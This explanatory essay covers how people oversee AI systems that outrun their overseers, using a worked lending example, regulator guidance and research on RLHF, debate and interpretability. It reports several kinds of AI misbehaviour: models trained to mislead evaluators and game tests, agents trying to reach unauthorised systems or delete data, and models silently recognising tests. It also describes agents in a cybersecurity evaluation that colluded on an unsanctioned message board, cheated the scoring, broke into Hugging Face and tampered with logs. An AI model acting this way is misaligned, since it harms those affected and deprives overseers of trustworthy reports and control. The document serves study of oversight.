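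Another option is to let a readable model make the decisions and use the black box to check them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body of insurance supervisors suggests using complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The lender could then read the reason for every refusal from the readable model, and a reviewer would look at the refused applications that the black box would have approved.

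### Waivers and the last resort

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators allow some models that miss the explainability standard, on three conditions. The model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, its gap in explainability must be limited, and the firm must add sufficient safeguards. These could include automatic shut-offs and frequent checks, some by outsiders, that the model gives consistent outputs. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

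The first condition depends on what the firm compares the model with, because almost any black box would look good against a weak alternative. The paper suggests that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with challenger models on substantially different inputs. In a case study in the FSB's draft, a large bank made such a comparison for a trading model. The machine-learning version did not consistently outperform the existing one and was harder to assess, so the bank postponed it.

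Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how large a "limited" gap may be, and cdbf.ch advises treating the notion with caution. The lender could measure the gap as the amount by which its notices' failure rate exceeds the 5% limit. It should do this separately for each group, because a waiver based on the overall rate of 4% would hide the 30% failure rate among people with short histories.

When controls are not enough, the FSB's last resort is a more explainable model, even if it performs worse. Suppose the lender's best readable model wrongly declines 140 people a month instead of 100 and approves no more defaulters. The lender would lose 80,000 a month before any review. But its reviewers could now see why the model declined someone. If they found 60% of the wrong declines and overturned nine correct ones, as they did with good explanations in the earlier example, the results would be:

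| Option | Wrong declines left | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no review | 100 | 0 |
| Black box, review without usable explanations | 70 | −70,000 |
| Black box, review with good explanations | 40 | 45,000 |
| Readable model, no review | 140 | −80,000 |
| Readable model, review | 56 | 11,800 |

The less accurate, readable model is the better choice here if the black box's explanations are unusable, but the worse choice if they are good. If reviewers rescued fewer than 79 of the 140, the lender would make more money from the black box with no review, although more applicants would stay wrongly declined. Switching to the readable model and skipping review would produce the worst result in the table.

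### Checking the reviewers

Firms often offer human review as a catch-all safeguard. However, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB questioned this practice in May 2026. They suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

Accountability is necessary, but the responsible executive also needs to know whether the reviewers are finding the 100 wrongly declined applicants. The FSB's draft, published the following month, says overseers need the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. It tells firms to investigate when people rubber-stamp nearly everything or override a system so often that something must be wrong with it.

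Override rates are useful only for spotting extreme cases. In the lender's trial, reviewers with explanations overturned 69 of 1,000 declines, so someone who overturns none in 200 is almost certainly not reviewing them. But a reviewer could overturn 7% of declines at random and look normal. The lender can learn more by planting files it knows the model got wrong. If a reviewer normally catches 60% of such errors, she will catch seven or fewer out of 20 only about 2% of the time. A score that low is a reason to look at her workload, training or the explanations she receives, and to stop counting her review as a safeguard until it improves.

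An AI agent may act too often for anyone to approve each step. DIGIT reports that a life insurer in the FSB's final report found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent also tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final guidance calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people.

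Triggers for human approval need testing. The FSB's draft suggests requiring approval for transactions above a certain value. If a lender set that value at 5,000, an agent could make 200 payments of 4,900 and move 980,000 without human approval. The lender would need a second trigger based on the day's total.

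## Overseeing systems that outperform their overseers

With enough time, the lender's reviewer could have made each decision herself. Suppose the lender now buys a model that reads ten years of an applicant's transactions and predicts default better than any of the lender's staff. The model rejects a man and explains that the timing of his transfers between accounts resembles that of borrowers who later defaulted. The reviewer can confirm that he made the transfers, but she can't tell whether the pattern means anything. Because the model has a better record than she does, she also has little reason to trust her doubts.

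An explanation helps a reviewer judge a model's decision only if wrong decisions come with less convincing explanations than right ones. Suppose a model screens applications, 10% of its declines are wrong, and 95% of the right ones come with an explanation that convinces her. If only 30% of the wrong ones convince her, then 3.4% of the declines she finds convincing are wrong. If 90% of the wrong ones convince her, the figure is 9.5%, close to the original 10%, so she has learned almost nothing from the explanations. Rerunning the model on altered files would not help her much, because the model may really have used the details it cited and still have been wrong to use them.

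### Models trained for approval

Developers can make this problem worse by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't recognise a mistake, training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

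*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program the model had written, which they could run. Evaluators in both tasks did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

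| Task and source of the reward | Change in outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly rose. The evaluators were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The model had made up evidence before training too, but what it made up became more believable after training. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had fabricated.

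A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the passages, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The reviewers restored the full text in the first of the three settings, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

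The 70.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The reviewers do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say it has happened in commercial products that learned from users' feedback. But the lender's new model can use information that its reviewer can't, and neither version of the experiment matches that situation. In the original, both the model and its grader usually lacked the information they needed, and in the corrected version both had it.

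### Outputs that a machine can check

Sometimes nobody has to understand an output to know that it is right. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, together with a version in the programming language Lean. A Lean proof spells out every step in enough detail for a small program to check whether it follows from the earlier ones. Scientific American writes that Lean certification of another OpenAI proof, about the equations for fluid flow, "all but guarantees its correctness".

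When a computer has checked a proof, people can accept the result long before they can follow it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen left a problem in quantum information open in 2016, and OpenAI's models solved it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, expects to need some time to digest it, and calls the reasoning document that OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque". People can rely on the theorem without this document, even though it doesn't adequately explain why the theorem is true. Without a computer check, experts have to verify the proof themselves. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* noted that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

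Someone must still read the statement that Lean has checked, because a valid proof can be almost useless. For example, a lender might prove that its model never declines anyone with an income above 45,000, and discover later that the file records monthly income.

Most decisions have no such checker because their correctness does not follow from anything written down. An applicant's file cannot prove that she will repay. The lender might be able to prove that a higher income never raises anyone's risk score, or that three stated facts always lead to a decline. These guarantees would be valuable, but a model could satisfy both and still misjudge her. The lender eventually learns whether borrowers repay, but only after it has decided to lend to them.

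A checker that covers only part of what people want can also mislead them. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, training rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. One program passed everything its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. Before this training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its evaluator found the fault easily because the code was tidier.

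### Reasons that a weaker judge can check

Where no program can check the output, developers can train a model to give reasons that someone less capable can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They then rewarded a larger model, the prover, either for correct solutions that the verifier accepted or for wrong solutions that fooled it. They repeated these steps so that the verifier learned from the attempts to fool it.

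During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time got better at checking the honest solutions but worse at recognising the deliberately wrong ones. The method therefore helps when a model is trained to produce checkable solutions, but it could also be used to train a model to mislead the people checking it. School mathematics suits the method unusually well because every problem has a known answer, which is needed to calculate the reward. To train a model on loan decisions this way, a lender would need thousands of cases whose right answers it already knew.

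In debate, a related idea, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge needs to settle only the point on which the debaters disagree. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the debaters a story that the judges could not read, except for quotations verified by software. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. This is closer to the lender's situation than Wen and colleagues' experiment is, because the debaters knew more than the judge.

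Later results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. It measured the gap in ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point gap would give the stronger player about 91% of the points in a match. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates. When it had to find a hidden flaw in code, it succeeded only 10.0% of the time, and its chances fell further as the gap widened.

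A debate about the declined man could help the lender's reviewer if it depended on a fact she could look up, such as whether a transfer was really rent. But if both debaters agreed on every transfer and disagreed about whether the timing predicts default, she would have to choose between two arguments she couldn't assess. Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers have seldom tested debate and similar aids on subtle, misleading mistakes, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

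### Tracing the computation

An overseer could also stop relying on the model's words and look at its computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that draws this computation as an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the network's neurons, made of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
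2. They run a prompt through the original network and record which features are active. They add "error nodes" to the graph for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is A = a × w, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The researchers hold the rest of the network fixed, so that the contributions to a feature add up.
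4. They delete the parts that matter least. This usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They change some features in the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the model's own account of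 its reasoning, because changing the proposed cause changed the answer.

The method's coverage is limited, and it depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |
| Cases in which a smaller model's replacement predicted the same next word | 50% |
| Inputs to the steps in one example graph that came from features or the prompt, weighted by importance | 80% |
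| Influence on the output in that graph that ran from the prompt through features all the way | 61% |

The 50% comes from a test that left out words the smaller model found easy to predict. The last two figures differ because the unexplained share grows with each step. If features account for 80% of the inputs at every step, they account for 64% of a path with two steps and 51% of one with three. The graphs also record what information the network moves from one word to another, but not why.

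If the method also worked on a quarter of prompts for a language model that decides loans, the lender would get useful graphs for about 250 of its 1,000 monthly declines. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. The lender would then spend 250 to 500 hours a month on those graphs, plus the time it spent on the 750 declines where the method failed.

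Even a complete graph would not show the reviewer whether the timing of the man's transfers predicts default. It would be more useful for finding a reason, such as his ethnicity, that she would reject without knowing more about credit. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models. They found that features representing those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases had nothing to do with the subject. An auditor can recognize this as a bad sign without being better than the model at its job.

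### Claims about individual neurons

Attribution graphs use a replacement network because most researchers had concluded that they couldn't interpret the original neurons. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons and store unrelated concepts in the same ones.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls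 the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of its neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after removing it.

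Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which explains why it responds to two otherwise unrelated questions. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

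These results make neurons a more promising place to look, but they don't explain a decision to an overseer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so someone who can read each neuron still has to work out what they do together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number, to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or part of a word as the smallest. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on activations that hardly affect that average.

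testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

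Another Anthropic method turns a network's internal state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations, so a fluent description could be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

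### One failure in a million

Overseers who can't follow a system's reasoning can still count its failures. But counting becomes impractical when even one failure would be a disaster. By the same calculation that gave the lender its 59 redraws, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
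| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

At 1,000 declines a month, the lender would need about 250 years to complete the trials in the last row. If the tester found one failure, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same conclusion.

A computer can run three million simulated cases much faster than that, but someone or something has to recognise any failures. If checkers accept 70% of wrong outputs, the tester needs about ten million trials with no detected failures. The trials must also resemble real use. Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes recognise a test without saying so. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, no number of tests can establish how it behaves the rest of the time.

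### How much safety can rest on interpretability

This is the main reason to hope that researchers can find dangerous mechanisms by looking inside a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not deploy very powerful AI while ignorant of how it works. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

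Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no existing approach, including interpretability, was on track to show with high reliability that a model is not deceiving people. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several.

Much of this disagreement is about what it means when a search finds nothing. A reasoning trace that mentions no improper influence is reassuring only if the model's traces usually mention such influences when they are present. A search that finds no dangerous hidden goal is reassuring only if it usually finds the ones that exist. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues took a position close to Nanda's about their own tools. They wrote that there was a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters for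 safety, and that finding no problems could therefore change the estimate of danger only modestly.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults in a model and asking auditors to find them, much as the lender plants wrong declines to test its reviewers. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. One detection method looks for bad behaviour in a network's internal activations. An earlier version of it scored 99.3% on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a secret cue. A score of 100% means that the method ranks every bad output above every good one, and 50% is chance. When Wen and colleagues tried a later version on their own models, which nobody had deliberately trained to mislead, it did little better than chance.

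Both companies have since changed their approach. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on particular safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that an important influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

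Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason he gives is that reading a model's outputs and reasoning traces may become less effective. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

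The update means that neither team now treats complete understanding as its main route to safety. This is compatible with Amodei's goal, because an auditor may be able to detect most problems without understanding the whole network. Cammarata is more optimistic, and thinks researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they misread the early evidence. If he is right, complete explanations may be closer than the two teams expected. But nobody has yet shown that readable neurons make a search for hidden goals reliable enough to base a decision on the search finding nothing.

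### Explaining an incident afterwards

An explanation can also help after a system has caused harm, when there is time to study the records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

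The investigators could establish a lot about what happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat in the evaluation, and over several days they worked together on getting the scoring system to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Logs suit such findings because they record who did what and when.

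Motives are harder to establish. According to noze, the investigators inferred that the agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They could draw on what the agents wrote and did, but 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt reports that agents had also tried to tamper with logs. A reasoning trace from such an agent is evidence of what it wrote, and an investigator has to compare it with records the agent could not change. A lender or hospital that lets an agent act on its own should therefore keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

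Some causes of an AI agent's misbehaviour don't appear in any log. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need access to the training records to answer the first question, and would have to rerun the model under changed conditions, as the validator does with the lender's files, to answer the second. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

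### Whether anyone requires a level of explanation

No leading developer's safety framework appears to state how well people must be able to explain a model before the developer may use or release it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied safeguards mainly to what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework came closest to a requirement about explanation. It proposed automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning and accepted that other measures would be necessary once a model could reason effectively in ways people can't monitor, but it didn't specify what test result would show that a model had reached that point.

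The three main proposals before the US Congress would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them appears to set a required level of explanation. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, but it does not specify how to test this ability or what to do if the system has become better at the task than they are.

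A developer could write such a requirement now. It might require auditors who don't know which models contain a planted hidden goal to find the goal in each of 59 altered models, which would show with 95% confidence that they find more than 95% of goals of that kind. They would also have to examine unaltered models, because otherwise an auditor could pass by reporting a hidden goal every time. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that the developer should not assume the same detection rate for goals that nobody planted.
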